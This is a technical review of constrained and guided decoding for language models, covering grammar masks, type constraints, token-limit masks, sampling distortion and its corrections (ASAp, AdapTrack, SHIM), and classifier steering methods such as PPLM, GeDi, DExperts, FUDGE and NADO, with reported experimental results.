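The commercial providers were the most cautious. OpenAI's interface accepted only 9 per cent of the hard schemas, but all its outputs for those it accepted were valid. Geng and colleagues infer that the providers deliberately support only the features they can enforce. These results date from January 2025, before XGrammar was rebuilt. Most of the researchers who built the benchmark worked for Microsoft, which develops Guidance.

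### Rules that a grammar cannot express

A grammar can't ensure that a program compiles. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript whose compiler checks types, so a program may use only names that exist and must pass each function the type of value it expects. Context-free grammars cannot express these rules. Mündler and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the compilation errors in TypeScript written by six open-weight models were type errors, and only 6 per cent were syntax errors.

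The type-checking engine extends the parser's state with a record of the declared names and their types. In one example, a line breaks off after `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects a string. The grammar permits `, 10)` next, which is what CodeLlama 34B wrote without a type constraint, and the program did not compile. The engine searches for operations that produce a string from a number, finds `.toString()`, and allows the tokens that begin it. The model then completes the line correctly.

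Such a search is too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. When the researchers tried it, every program exceeded the five-minute limit. Instead, they draw a token and check only that one. If it fails, they set its probability to zero and draw again, which gives the same distribution as a full mask. For Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the first draw passed 99.4 per cent of the time.

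On HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, the method reduced the number of programs that did not compile by 75 and 56 per cent respectively. Eliminating all syntax errors would have reduced it by 9 and 5 per cent. The median time per program rose by 39 and 52 per cent. The proportion of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5 per cent in relative terms, since a program with correct types can still compute the wrong result.

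Because the engine covers only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and regenerated only the others with it. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the comparison with the constraint active from the start, and the result reversed. At the lowest of three temperature settings, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82 per cent of the HumanEval tasks without the constraint and 72 per cent with it. Unconstrained generation scored higher for all six models.

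They trace the loss to valid programs that the engine rejects. When Gemma 2 2B wrote programs without constraints, 4,231 compiled, and the engine would have blocked 982 of these, or 23 per cent. In one task, the model calls a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and defines it further down, which TypeScript allows. The engine doesn't support this, so after the model writes `is`, the engine steers it to the built-in function `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it reached the limit.

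An engine is sound if it accepts only valid texts, and complete if it accepts all of them. The guarantee requires only soundness, and it nearly held here. Excluding runs that hit a limit, 0.69 per cent of the constrained programs were invalid. The engine's incompleteness caused the damage. Biagiola and colleagues confirmed this with TOML, a configuration file format simple enough for a complete engine. With that engine, masking raised performance by between 2.5 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model and 54 per cent for a two-billion-parameter model. When they removed features from the engine, performance fell by up to 97 per cent. The first TypeScript experiment therefore supports a narrower use of type constraints, in which a developer generates code without constraints, compiles it, and applies the constraints only to programs that fail to compile.

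Other researchers have extended masking to what a program means. *ChopChop* (2025) reports that CodeLlama-7B, constrained only by a grammar, wrote English prose that parsed as a program. Its own method can require the output to be equivalent to a given program, which excludes such prose because the words are undefined variables. *TreeCoder* (2025) uses rust-analyzer, a tool that reports errors in Rust code as programmers type, and this raised the share of programs that compiled from 64 to 88 per cent. The other 12 per cent still failed to compile, as rust-analyzer catches many errors but does not decide whether a valid completion exists. *AGDecode* (2026) points out that checking meaning also takes much more time than checking syntax.

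### When the tokens run out

Mündler and colleagues give an example in which CodeLlama was about to call `.sort` on a number. Numbers have no such method, so the engine steered the model to `.toString`, and the model then chained one valid call after another without finishing the statement. Every prefix could still have become a valid program, but generation never reached the end marker.

A grammar mask has the same weakness. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps opening braces in a JSON file. Each new brace is allowed because a long enough text could still close them all. But users and providers limit the number of tokens, and if the model reaches the limit before closing them, the file is invalid. This can happen even in `{"x": integer}`, since state 8 always allows another digit. To the researchers' knowledge, no current system, including Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's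 interface, guarantees valid text within a given number of tokens.

To ensure that the text is complete by the token limit, the engine works backward from that limit. Let B(s, k) be 1 if the automaton can get from state s to a complete text with k more tokens, and 0 otherwise. B(s, 0) is 1 only if the text is already complete. For larger k, B(s, k) is 1 if at least one token leads from s to a state s′ with B(s′, k − 1) = 1. Repeated end markers fill any unused places, so texts shorter than the limit also count. The engine computes this table before generation starts. Then, when k tokens remain, it allows only tokens that lead to a state s′ with B(s′, k − 1) = 1.

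Suppose every token in the example is a single character. With one token left in state 8, the mask removes all digits and leaves only `}`. With two tokens left in state 5, it removes the minus sign, because a digit and a brace would still have to follow. An ordinary mask would permit the digits and the minus sign.

Dang and colleagues tested both masks on 1,000 function-calling tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The length-aware mask produced valid output 100 per cent of the time, for both JSON and Python-like function calls. The ordinary mask produced valid JSON about 95 per cent of the time and valid Python-like calls 98 to 99 per cent of the time. They measured these rates in populations of 4 and 16 partial texts, where resampling can replace a failing text with a copy of a better one, so the ordinary mask's rate may differ for texts generated singly.

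Masking added little time, partly because the engine stores the automaton as matrices of zeros and ones and checks all tokens at once on the graphics processor. The model took 1.69 milliseconds per token without a mask, 1.08 times as long with the ordinary mask, and 1.10 times as long with the length-aware mask. But the method works only for formats that a finite automaton can describe. If a format requires a stack, the number of possible situations is unlimited, so a table with one row per state can't cover them.

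The length-aware mask also closes the brace even if the model hasn't finished the number. If the model is writing 4200000 and reaches the limit after 4200, the file is valid but contains the wrong value. The ordinary mask would have left a broken file, which the receiving program would have detected. Like the ordinary mask, the length-aware mask ignores differences in h among the tokens it keeps.

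## Why does masking tokens change which valid outputs come out?

The exact rule multiplies a token's probability by h, the probability that the base model would go on to produce a valid text after that token. A mask instead multiplies it by 0 if no valid text is possible and by 1 otherwise. A token after which the base model would succeed once in a million attempts therefore gets the same factor as one after which it would always succeed. All the finished texts are valid, but some come out much more often than in the target distribution and others much less often.

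### How a mask changes a text's probability

At each step, the permitted tokens have a total probability m under the base model, which we can call the unmasked mass. Rescaling divides each permitted token's probability by m. Multiplying the steps along a valid text w, with the end marker as the last step, gives

Masked(w) = P(w) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

The target distribution divides P(w) by the same number, Z, for every valid text, whereas masking divides it by a product that depends on the path. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the formula for pairs of texts in *AdapTrack* and point out that the two products do not cancel. If a text passes through positions where the grammar forbids most of what the base model would have written, its product is small, so masking inflates its probability.

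Alpay and Senturk give an example with only two valid texts, "a" and "ba". The base model starts with "a" (probability 0.6) or "b" (0.4). After "a", it stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes another "a". After "b", it writes "a" with probability 0.01 and otherwise another "b". After "ba", it always stops.

| | "a" | "ba" |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.004 |
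| Unmasked mass at each step | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0.01, 1 |
| Product of the masses | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Masked probability | 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.004 / 0.01 = 0.4 |
| Target probability | 0.06 / 0.064 = 0.9375 | 0.004 / 0.064 = 0.0625 |

Both letters can begin a valid text, so the mask removes nothing at the first step and the model writes b 40 per cent of the time. It then puts 99 per cent of its probability on a second b, but the mask removes that option, so the model always writes a. As a result, "ba" comes out 40 per cent of the time, which is 6.4 times its target probability of 6.25 per cent. In general, masking multiplies a text's target probability by Z divided by the product of its masses, which is 0.064 / 0.01 here.

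The exact rule would have adjusted the probabilities one step earlier. Since h is 0.1 after a and 0.01 after b, the rule lowers the probability of starting with b to 0.4 × 0.01 / 0.064 = 0.0625. Alpay and Senturk prove that the KL divergence between the masked and the exact choice at a single step is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest h among the permitted tokens. The ratio here is 10, so the limit is 3.3 bits, but the actual divergence is 0.7 bits.

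When masking forces a token, the probability of the resulting text does not depend on how unlikely that token was. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model that writes two letters, each A or B, where only AA is forbidden. If the model starts with A half the time, masking produces AB half the time, even if the model would write B after A only once in 10,000 cases. In the target distribution, AB would have a probability of about 0.0001.

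Li and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary code completion. They asked a model for a function that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gave a probability of 57 per cent to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, 19 per cent to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2 per cent to `matrix_power`, which does something else. With a mask, `matrix_power` rose to 58 per cent. Several valid names begin with `matrix`, so the mask permitted that token. The model then gave 99.6 per cent to `rank`, but the mask removed it, leaving `power` as the most likely token.

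Even a mild constraint favours long texts. Suppose the unmasked mass is 0.95 at every position. Masking divides each text's probability by the product of these masses, which is the same for texts of equal length, so their relative frequencies don't change. But the product for 100 tokens is 13 times smaller than for 50, so masking raises the probability of the longer text relative to the shorter one by a factor of 13. In an experiment with balanced brackets and a toy language model, Nie and colleagues found an average length of 5.9 symbols under a mask, compared with 2.8 in the target distribution.

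### Learning from dead ends

Park and colleagues' 2024 algorithm ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures) starts as a mask and learns from dead ends. When a text reaches a position where the grammar forbids some tokens, ASAp records their probability as lost and lowers the estimates for all the prefixes that led there. It then uses the improved estimates to generate the next text for the same prompt.

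In the two-string example, a first text that begins with b lowers the estimate after b from 1 to 0.01. The next text then has a 0.004 / 0.604, or 0.7 per cent, probability of starting with b, well below the correct 6.25 per cent, because ASAp has not yet visited a and its estimate there is still 1. The ratio is correct only after ASAp has visited both branches. A real grammar has a vast number of branches, which helps explain why early estimates can be worse than using no estimates.

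Melcer and colleagues implement ASAp without a mask. After an error, their version removes the faulty text from the distribution and restarts from the beginning. Removing faulty texts leaves the ratios between valid ones unchanged, so every text it returns follows the target distribution exactly, as in rejection sampling. They checked this with a model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. For eight different sets of forbidden strings, ASAp's KL divergence from the target was at most 0.0014, no more than they measured with nothing forbidden.

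ASAp has to run the model many times because it must discover each faulty text separately. The researchers had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, write lipograms, texts that avoid a particular letter, for five tasks, banning each of the five vowels in turn. On average, ASAp ran the model 321 times for every token in its answers. It often reached the limit of 2,000 runs after a few words. For instance, when asked to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A, it got as far as "History of Intelligence".

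### Going back part of the way

Melcer and colleagues' method, Approximately Aligned Decoding, also removes each faulty text from the distribution but keeps the beginning of that text. It goes through the tokens from the start and compares each one's probability before and after the removal. If the probability has fallen, the method keeps the token with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. At the first token it rejects, it draws a replacement and continues from there. Removing one text barely changes the probabilities near the beginning, so the method usually goes back only a short way.

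In the lipogram test, this took 4.2 model runs per token. Four AI researchers who did not know which method had produced each text rated the resulting texts 4.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.6 for masking and 1.7 for ASAp. Unconstrained answers scored 4.7, but all of them broke the rule. The masked answers often avoided the letter by misspelling words ("computionl modeles") or substituting similar-looking Cyrillic letters. The ratings are only a rough guide because they cover 25 texts per method.

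Approximately Aligned Decoding is not exact because it corrects its choices only after an error. Text that passes through a risky position without an error keeps its inflated probability. The three-letter test forbade every string that began with A except AAC. The KL divergence from the target was 0.38 with a mask and 0.15 with Approximately Aligned Decoding.

AdapTrack, Li and colleagues' method, maintains the same estimates as ASAp but applies them immediately to the text it is writing, checking after every new token. Whenever the estimates change, it goes through the tokens already chosen and keeps each one with a probability equal to its corrected probability divided by its previous probability. If it drops a token, it draws a different one for that position.

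If AdapTrack begins the two-string example with b, the mask then permits only 1 per cent of the base model's probability. This lowers the corrected probability of b from 0.4 to 0.0066, since the estimate for a is still 1. AdapTrack therefore keeps b about one time in 60 and otherwise switches to a. It then corrects the estimate for a as well, which sometimes sends it back to b. The total probability of "ba" over all branches is exactly 0.0625. In the PyTorch example, AdapTrack keeps `matrix` less than 1 per cent of the time, so the model can write `linalg.matrix_rank`.

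Li and colleagues tested the method on 419 functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. Version 2 keeps these functions under longer names that begin with `compat.v1`. The prompt did not reveal the version, and the mask allowed only names that exist in version 2. Four models of about seven billion parameters produced the right name 10 to 21 per cent of the time with an ordinary mask and 45 to 61 per cent with AdapTrack. The researchers designed this test to trigger the problem. On 1,000 files from GitHub that use the same functions, the rates were 30 to 36 per cent with the ordinary mask and 41 to 49 per cent with AdapTrack.

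They also measured how close the method came to the target distribution, using Mistral-7B and 2,000 texts per problem. Their divergences include an unknown constant for each problem, so only differences between methods on the same problems are meaningful. AdapTrack's divergence was 2.1 lower than masking's on 15 string-processing problems and 3.0 lower on six problems that required parsing sentences into trees. On 15 problems about bit-string operations, it was only 0.1 lower. ASAp did slightly worse than masking on the string and bit problems and no better on the tree problems.

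AdapTrack needed about 20 per cent more model runs than masking when the mask enforced TensorFlow's version 1 names, and 60 per cent more for version 2. Letting it go back only two to eight tokens preserved most of the benefit.

A faithful sampler cannot correct a grammar engine's errors. AdapTrack, using the type-checking engine for TypeScript, raised Qwen2.5 Coder 7B's success on HumanEval's programming tasks from 64 to 69 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without any constraint. On MBPP, it raised StarCoder2 7B's success from 52 to 54 per cent, still below the 57 per cent the model scored without the constraint. Li and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the engine's limitations, which fits the later finding that the engine rejects many valid programs.

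### A correction trained in advance

ASAp and AdapTrack need extra computation during generation. SHIM, the parser-based predictor in *The Parser Already Knows*, needs little, because the researchers train it once per grammar on 1,000 unmasked texts. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of its estimate of h to the score of every token the mask permits. It can't bring back a forbidden token, so the output is still guaranteed to be valid.

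The parser's state lags behind in the middle of a symbol, so SHIM also uses the candidate token and the state of the lexer, which tracks the letters of the unfinished symbol.

The researchers tested SHIM on 14 grammars for short formulas about strings of bits, taken from a program-synthesis competition, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model. Averaging their results over the grammars gives:

| Method | KL divergence from the target | Seconds per text |
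|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 texts per grammar | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM with only the candidate token as input | 0.129 | 2.45 |

SHIM with logistic regression was even faster than masking. The researchers think this is because it avoids prefixes that force the model into long completions, so its texts are shorter. The comparison puts ASAp at a disadvantage, since ASAp can need thousands of texts before its estimates start to converge. But ASAp already took far longer than SHIM to generate 100 texts, and it was further from the target than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars.

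The divergences in the table probably understate the distortion. The researchers compared the methods' probabilities only on the valid texts among 1,000 samples from the base model, rescaled to add up to one. If masking inflates the probability of a text that did not appear in those samples, the measure leaves it out. A text like `matrix_power` would often be missing.

They also tried four database questions from Spider, a collection that pairs English questions with SQL queries. With logistic regression, SHIM came closer to the target than masking did on three of them. On one of the three, the divergence fell from 0.082 to 0.030. On the fourth question, the only one that required combining two tables, it rose from 0.251 to 0.375. SHIM averaged 4.8 seconds per query, compared with 3.9 for masking.

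With the full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes on a single query, while SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds. ASAp tracks every possible way of parsing the text separately, and its memory use grew by 7 to 8 megabytes with each token. For one of the four questions, the researchers had to simplify the grammar before ASAp would finish. Four questions are too few to establish how accurate SHIM is on SQL, but a gap of more than a thousandfold in running time leaves little doubt that it is much faster than ASAp.

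SHIM needs a base model that sometimes produces valid texts without steering. If only 0.4 per cent of its texts are valid, as with the SQLite test files in an earlier experiment, 1,000 training texts contain about four valid ones. The predictor then has almost no valid examples from which to learn which prefixes are likely to lead to valid texts.

### Faster decoding keeps the distortion

Many providers combine masks with speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small draft model propose several tokens that the large model then checks in one pass. If the large model gives a proposed token probability p and the draft model gives it q, the system accepts the token whenever p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds q, with probability proportional to the difference.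 The resulting tokens follow the large model's distribution exactly, so developers call the method lossless.

With a grammar, the system masks both models' probabilities before checking the draft. Nie and colleagues prove that the output then has exactly the same distribution as under ordinary masking. The proof assumes that the decoder receives only the list of permitted next tokens from the grammar, applies the standard acceptance rule to the masked probabilities, and restores the grammar's state correctly after a rejection. The check is lossless relative to the masked distribution, so such a decoder samples from the target distribution only if ordinary masking already does.

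Total variation measures the distance between two distributions as the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. It is 0.34 in the two-string example. In 33 combinations of models and grammars, the distribution of generated texts was within 0.007 of the one the proof predicts.

The result does not rule out speculative decoders that use more than the list of permitted tokens. If the system multiplies the large model's masked probabilities by h before the check, the output follows the target distribution. Nie and colleagues confirmed this for small JSON formats where they could compute h exactly. The output distribution came within 0.005 of the target, and the system still accepted about 95 per cent of the draft tokens.

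In a speed test on less restricted formats, they estimated h for the four most likely tokens by running the large model further. This method generated 61 tokens per second, compared with 87 for speculative decoding with an ordinary mask and 34 for masking without speculation. They did not measure how close the estimates brought the output to the target distribution.

### When the distortion matters

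The formula limits how much masking can distort the distribution. The unmasked mass at each step is at most 1, so masking never gives a valid text less than its base probability P(w), which is Z times its target probability. The total variation distance between the masked and target distributions is therefore at most 1 − Z. If a model gets a format right nine times out of ten without a mask, as with the simple function calls in JSONSchemaBench, masking can misplace at most a tenth of the probability.

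Ordinary programming is often in this range. Melcer and colleagues ran StarCoder2, a code model, on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, and blocked function and variable names that do not exist. With the 15-billion-parameter version, all the methods produced identical programs for 80 per cent of the tasks. Over the whole benchmark, 30.8 per cent of programs passed their tests with masking and 31.6 per cent with ASAp. On the tasks where the outputs differed, 22 per cent passed with masking and 26 per cent with ASAp.

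A low Z permits a large distortion but doesn't by itself cause one, since only differences in h between permitted tokens matter. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, a text is a string of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones, and the base model writes a one with probability 0.7 at each position. A mask changes nothing until the text contains 15 ones, and then it forces zeros. Since the ones come too early, the distance from the target is 0.91. The exact rule lowers the probability of a one to 0.48 at the first position. This format has no nesting and needs only 496 automaton states, so masking can cause a large distortion even when the grammar is simple.

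The purpose of the output also matters. For someone who needs one correct query, masking is a problem only if it replaces the right answer with a wrong one. Someone generating varied inputs to test a program needs the whole distribution. *The Parser Already Knows* uses a grammar, adapted from Park and colleagues, that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string beginning with 1. If the base model writes both digits with equal probability, the target distribution gives each of the 17 strings the same probability. With masking, half of the outputs are 00000, so half of the tests would use the same input.

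Low valid mass also makes the distortion harder to correct. Suppose the average h among the permitted tokens is M and every estimate of h is within δ of the true value. Nie and colleagues prove that the total variation distance at that step is at most δ/(M − δ). With M = 0.07, which is typical of their small JSON formats, a δ of 0.01 limits the distance to 0.17. If M were one in a million, the same δ would leave no guarantee, although estimates with the right ratios would still work.

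Masking is sometimes more useful than sampling from the target distribution. For balanced brackets with Qwen3-8B, Nie and colleagues report a distance of 0.99995 between masking and the target, close to the maximum of 1. The model almost never writes balanced brackets without a mask, and the empty text counts as balanced, so the empty text makes up more than 99.99 per cent of the target distribution. An exact sampler would return nothing almost every time, whereas masking produces brackets. For a task like this, it makes sense to improve the prompt first. A prompt that leads the model to write the format more often raises Z, which lowers the limit on the distortion and gives the target distribution more usable texts.

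## How does a classifier steer toward a property that no grammar can check?

A grammar mask works because some tokens make success impossible. Hardly any token rules out a tone or topic, so a mask based on a reachability test would remove almost none. But h, the probability of future success, still differs between tokens. For instance, a base model rarely goes on to write formally after "hey mate". Researchers therefore train a classifier on examples and use its predictions to guide generation.

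Metre and rhyme fall between the properties a grammar can check and those it can't. Yang and Klein point out that Hafez, an earlier poetry generator, enforces metre and rhyme with hard constraints and could pass their couplet test every time. But such constraints ignore differences in h and don't extend to topic or formality. Yang and Klein wanted one method for all of these properties, so they treated the couplet as if no rule could check it until it was finished.

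### Changing the model's activations

PPLM, an early method of this kind, uses the classifier to change the model's internal state. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, computes layers of numbers called activations for each token it reads. It stores some of them in a cache, and earlier text affects later predictions only through this cache. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, leave the weights alone and alter the cache at every step:

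1. Run the model on the prefix and have the classifier compute the log-probability that the text has the desired attribute.
2. Calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the cache would raise that log-probability fastest, and move the cache a step in that direction. Repeat this three to ten times.
3. Run the model with the altered cache and sample the next token.

The guide can be very small. For topics, it is a list of words, and its score is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is on the list. For sentiment, it is a single-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the language model. In both cases, each update takes into account only the next token.

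Following the gradient alone soon produces nonsense that the classifier scores highly. PPLM therefore penalizes moving away from the original next-token probabilities, and mixes the altered probabilities with the original ones before sampling.

Human judges rated 11 per cent of the unsteered texts as on topic, and 47 per cent of the steered ones. For sentiment, steering raised the share of texts with the right tone from 19 to 40 per cent, but lowered average fluency from 3.5 to 2.8 on a five-point scale. This drop did not show up in perplexity, the automatic measure of fluency, which stayed at 42. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that model was choosing between at each step. A steady perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a text still reads well.

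Drawing several unsteered texts and keeping the one the classifier scored highest was just as effective for sentiment, at 42 per cent, and did not reduce fluency. For topics, it reached only 16 per cent. The base model often writes something cheerful or gloomy by chance, but it rarely writes about religion, so a handful of samples seldom includes one on that topic. Using both techniques gave the right sentiment 74 per cent of the time, with a fluency of 3.3.

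### Comparing two language models

PPLM is slow because it runs the model forward and backward several times per token. An ordinary classifier is also expensive if it has to read the prefix once with each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, instead use a language model as the classifier. They train a small model to write in two modes, such as positive and negative, and a code at the start of the text selects the mode. If both modes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

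P(desired | prefix + v) = P₊(prefix + v) / [P₊(prefix + v) + P₋(prefix + v)]

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the text in the desired and the undesired mode. One run in each mode covers every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the prefix is equally likely in both modes, and the small model has learned from film reviews. If "superb" has a probability of 0.04 in the positive mode and 0.01 in the negative mode, the formula gives it 0.8. If "cinematic" has a probability of 0.03 in both, it gets 0.5. Words typical of film reviews in general therefore gain no advantage. When Krause and colleagues had the small model generate text by itself, it tended to turn any prompt into a film review. When it guided the larger GPT2-XL, it could control the tone of text on other subjects. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance and 3.1 with PPLM.

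If the two modes were perfect models of positive and negative reviews, the formula would give the proportion of reviews beginning with these words that are positive. That proportion is h for the collection of reviews, but exact steering needs h for the base model. GeDi also departs from the formula by adjusting the probabilities for text length, raising the result to a power above 1, and removing some low-scoring tokens.

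Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separately trained models, an expert for the desired kind of text and an anti-expert for the undesired kind. They multiply the base model's probability for each token by

[P_expert(v | prefix) / P_anti-expert(v | prefix)]^α

where α sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is the factor by which the token changes the odds of success, h/(1 − h). So even with α = 1 and perfect experts, the method would weight tokens by these odds, and not by h. If success has a probability of 0.90 after one token and 0.99 after another, the exact rule treats them almost equally, whereas the odds favour the second by a factor of 11.

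The method limits the damage by first discarding tokens to which the base model gives low probability, so the experts can't cause them to be chosen. It needs only the base model's output probabilities, and Liu and colleagues used it on a version of GPT-3 whose interface gave probabilities for only the top 100 tokens.

### Predicting the finished text

An ordinary formality classifier judges finished texts, but steering requires one that can predict from an unfinished text whether the finished version will be formal. FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, trains such a classifier on every prefix of every training text. A formal sentence of twenty tokens yields twenty examples, from the first token alone to the whole sentence. All are labeled "formal", even though the first few tokens may contain no sign of formality.

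The best prediction for a prefix is then the proportion of training texts starting that way that have the property. If the base model wrote the training texts, this proportion estimates h. Few long prefixes occur twice, so the classifier has to generalise from similar ones. Yang and Klein use small recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads text token by token and needs less compute.

During generation, FUDGE repeats four steps:

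1. Take the 200 tokens that the base model considers most likely.
2. Append each of them to the prefix and have the classifier predict whether the finished text will have the property.
3. Add the logarithm of this prediction to the logarithm of the token's base probability.
4. Convert the sums back into probabilities that add up to one, and sample.

Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so with a perfect classifier and no cut-off, this would be the exact rule. The cut-off saves time but gives every excluded token a probability of zero, even if it is the only one that rhymes. On a topic task, changing the cut-off to 100 or 400 tokens had little effect on how often on-topic words appeared.

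One of FUDGE's couplets shows the difference between checking the text so far and predicting how the line will end. Shakespeare's first line ends in "fear", and FUDGE's second line is "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The model could have written "clear" right after "That's", the seventh syllable. A classifier that checks only whether the text rhymes so far would reward this, but the rhyme would fall on the eighth syllable of a ten-syllable line. FUDGE's future discriminator also receives the number of syllables left. "Pretty" doesn't rhyme with "fear", but it fills the eighth and ninth syllables and makes "clear" likely as the tenth.

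To train the classifiers, the researchers generated 10 million texts with GPT2-Medium. They then tested FUDGE on the first lines of 154 closing couplets by Shakespeare, with these results:

| Method | Success | Perplexity | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 44.3 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.21 | 55.8 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0 | 60.8 | 0.54 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 70.9 | 0.44 |

Success is the proportion of lines with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and grammaticality is a separate classifier's average estimate of how likely the text is to be grammatical. FUDGE succeeded twice as often as a model fine-tuned for the task, and its text was no less grammatical but had higher perplexity.

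Exact steering would also have made the text more surprising. The base model had no successes in 154 attempts, so its success rate is probably below 2 per cent, and even a perfect method would have to diverge from the model by more than 5 bits per line. Unusual verse also scores worse on perplexity and grammaticality. Shakespeare's lines have a perplexity of 334 and a grammaticality of 0.29.

PPLM and FUDGE differ in the quality of their classifiers as well as in how far ahead they look, so PPLM's score of zero doesn't show that looking one token ahead must fail. Yang and Klein found that PPLM's metre and rhyme classifiers were very poor, perhaps because the activations they take as input contain little usable information about sound. FUDGE's classifiers take the text itself as input.

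When steering toward a topic, FUDGE produced texts with an average of 0.59 different words from a held-out list of related words, compared with 0.48 for PPLM and 0.22 for the unsteered model. In paired comparisons, human judges found 74 per cent of FUDGE's texts on topic and 45 per cent of PPLM's. They also rated FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent than the unsteered model's, at 4.30 against 4.11. Perplexity rose only from 37 to 41, perhaps because there are many more ways to stay on topic than to complete a given couplet. FUDGE generated all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

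The gains were smaller in translation from informal Spanish into formal English. The average formality score, measured by a separately trained classifier, rose from 0.45 to 0.51. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. Rewriting the finished translations with a second model raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.9, because the rewritten sentences lost the original meaning. FUDGE kept the meaning much better, but it often changed little. In one example, it only capitalised the first letter of "that was what you had to do".

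### Training on the base model's own texts

FUDGE's classifiers for couplets and topics learned from text that the base model had written, while its formality classifier learned from an existing collection of formal and informal English sentences. The formality classifier therefore estimated how likely a sentence in that collection was to be formal, given its first words. But the translation model may continue the same words quite differently.

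*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) addresses this mismatch. Its method, NADO, starts with any yes/no test of a finished text. The base model writes many texts, the test labels them, and a second network learns to predict the label from every prefix. In one pass, this network estimates the label for every possible next token, so NADO isn't limited to 200 candidates.

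The true h(prefix) is the average of h(prefix + v) over the next token v. Meng and colleagues add a penalty during training when the network's estimates don't satisfy this equation. They prove that if every estimate is within a factor δ of h and the estimates satisfy the equation exactly, the KL divergence from the target distribution stays below 2 ln δ, however long the text is.

Like SHIM, NADO learns little if the base model almost never passes the test, but a partly trained guide can produce more texts that pass. Training multiplies each text's weight by its base probability divided by its guided probability, so that the estimates still apply to the base model.

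This works even when the base model's own output is far from meeting the requirement. In one experiment, each sentence had to contain several given concepts. A base model that was not given the concepts included 8.5 per cent of them, and NADO raised this to 96 per cent. When the base model was given the concepts, NADO raised the figure from 87 to 97 per cent.

On formal translation, NADO reached a BLEU score of 20.8 and a formality of 0.54, compared with FUDGE's 18.0 and 0.51. Both used the same formality classifier for supervision and similar numbers of training examples. Meng and colleagues suspect that NADO improved on FUDGE because it better matches the base model. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate that effect from two other advantages. NADO's network also takes the Spanish sentence as input, which FUDGE's classifier doesn't, and it trains on translations of the same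 kind of conversation as in the test.

### Combining several properties

For the couplet task, Yang and Klein trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, and added the logarithms of all three predictions to the base model's scores. Their 10 million training texts contained essentially no correct couplets, so a single classifier for the whole task would have had almost no successes to learn from, but many of the texts satisfied one of the three requirements.

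Adding the logarithms assumes that the properties are independent once the prefix is fixed. Suppose half of the possible continuations have the right metre and half have the right rhyme. The method estimates that a quarter have both, but the true proportion could be anything from zero, if the two never occur together, to a half, if they always do. The error matters only if it differs between candidate tokens.

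For topics, Yang and Klein trained a classifier to predict whether a given word would appear later in the text. A text about space doesn't have to contain every word on the topic's list, so they asked for about four. If four words chosen at random from a list of N have to appear, each word is required with probability 4/N, so the method adds 4/N times the sum of the words' predicted log probabilities. This again treats the words as independent, although "planet" makes "orbit" more likely.

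The assumption becomes harder to defend when the requirements apply to successive parts of a text. In *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*, Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 write news articles from a headline and a planned function for each sentence, such as main event, previous event or evaluation. They compared three guides. One used only the current sentence's function, another also used those of earlier sentences, and the third used the whole plan.

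Spangher and colleagues report that using more of the plan generally made the articles more coherent and closer to the intended structure. However, the classifier scored only 0.65 out of 1 at predicting the current sentence's function, and its accuracy fell quickly for sentences further away. They therefore tried considering at most three sentences on either side of the current one and giving distant sentences less weight.

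### Turning up the strength

Learned guides are often too weak, and most of these methods have a setting that amplifies them. In PPLM, this setting is the size of the gradient step. GeDi raises the classifier's prediction to a power above 1. Liu and colleagues used α = 2 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment. With FUDGE, one could multiply the logarithm of the prediction by a constant, which is equivalent to raising the prediction to a power.

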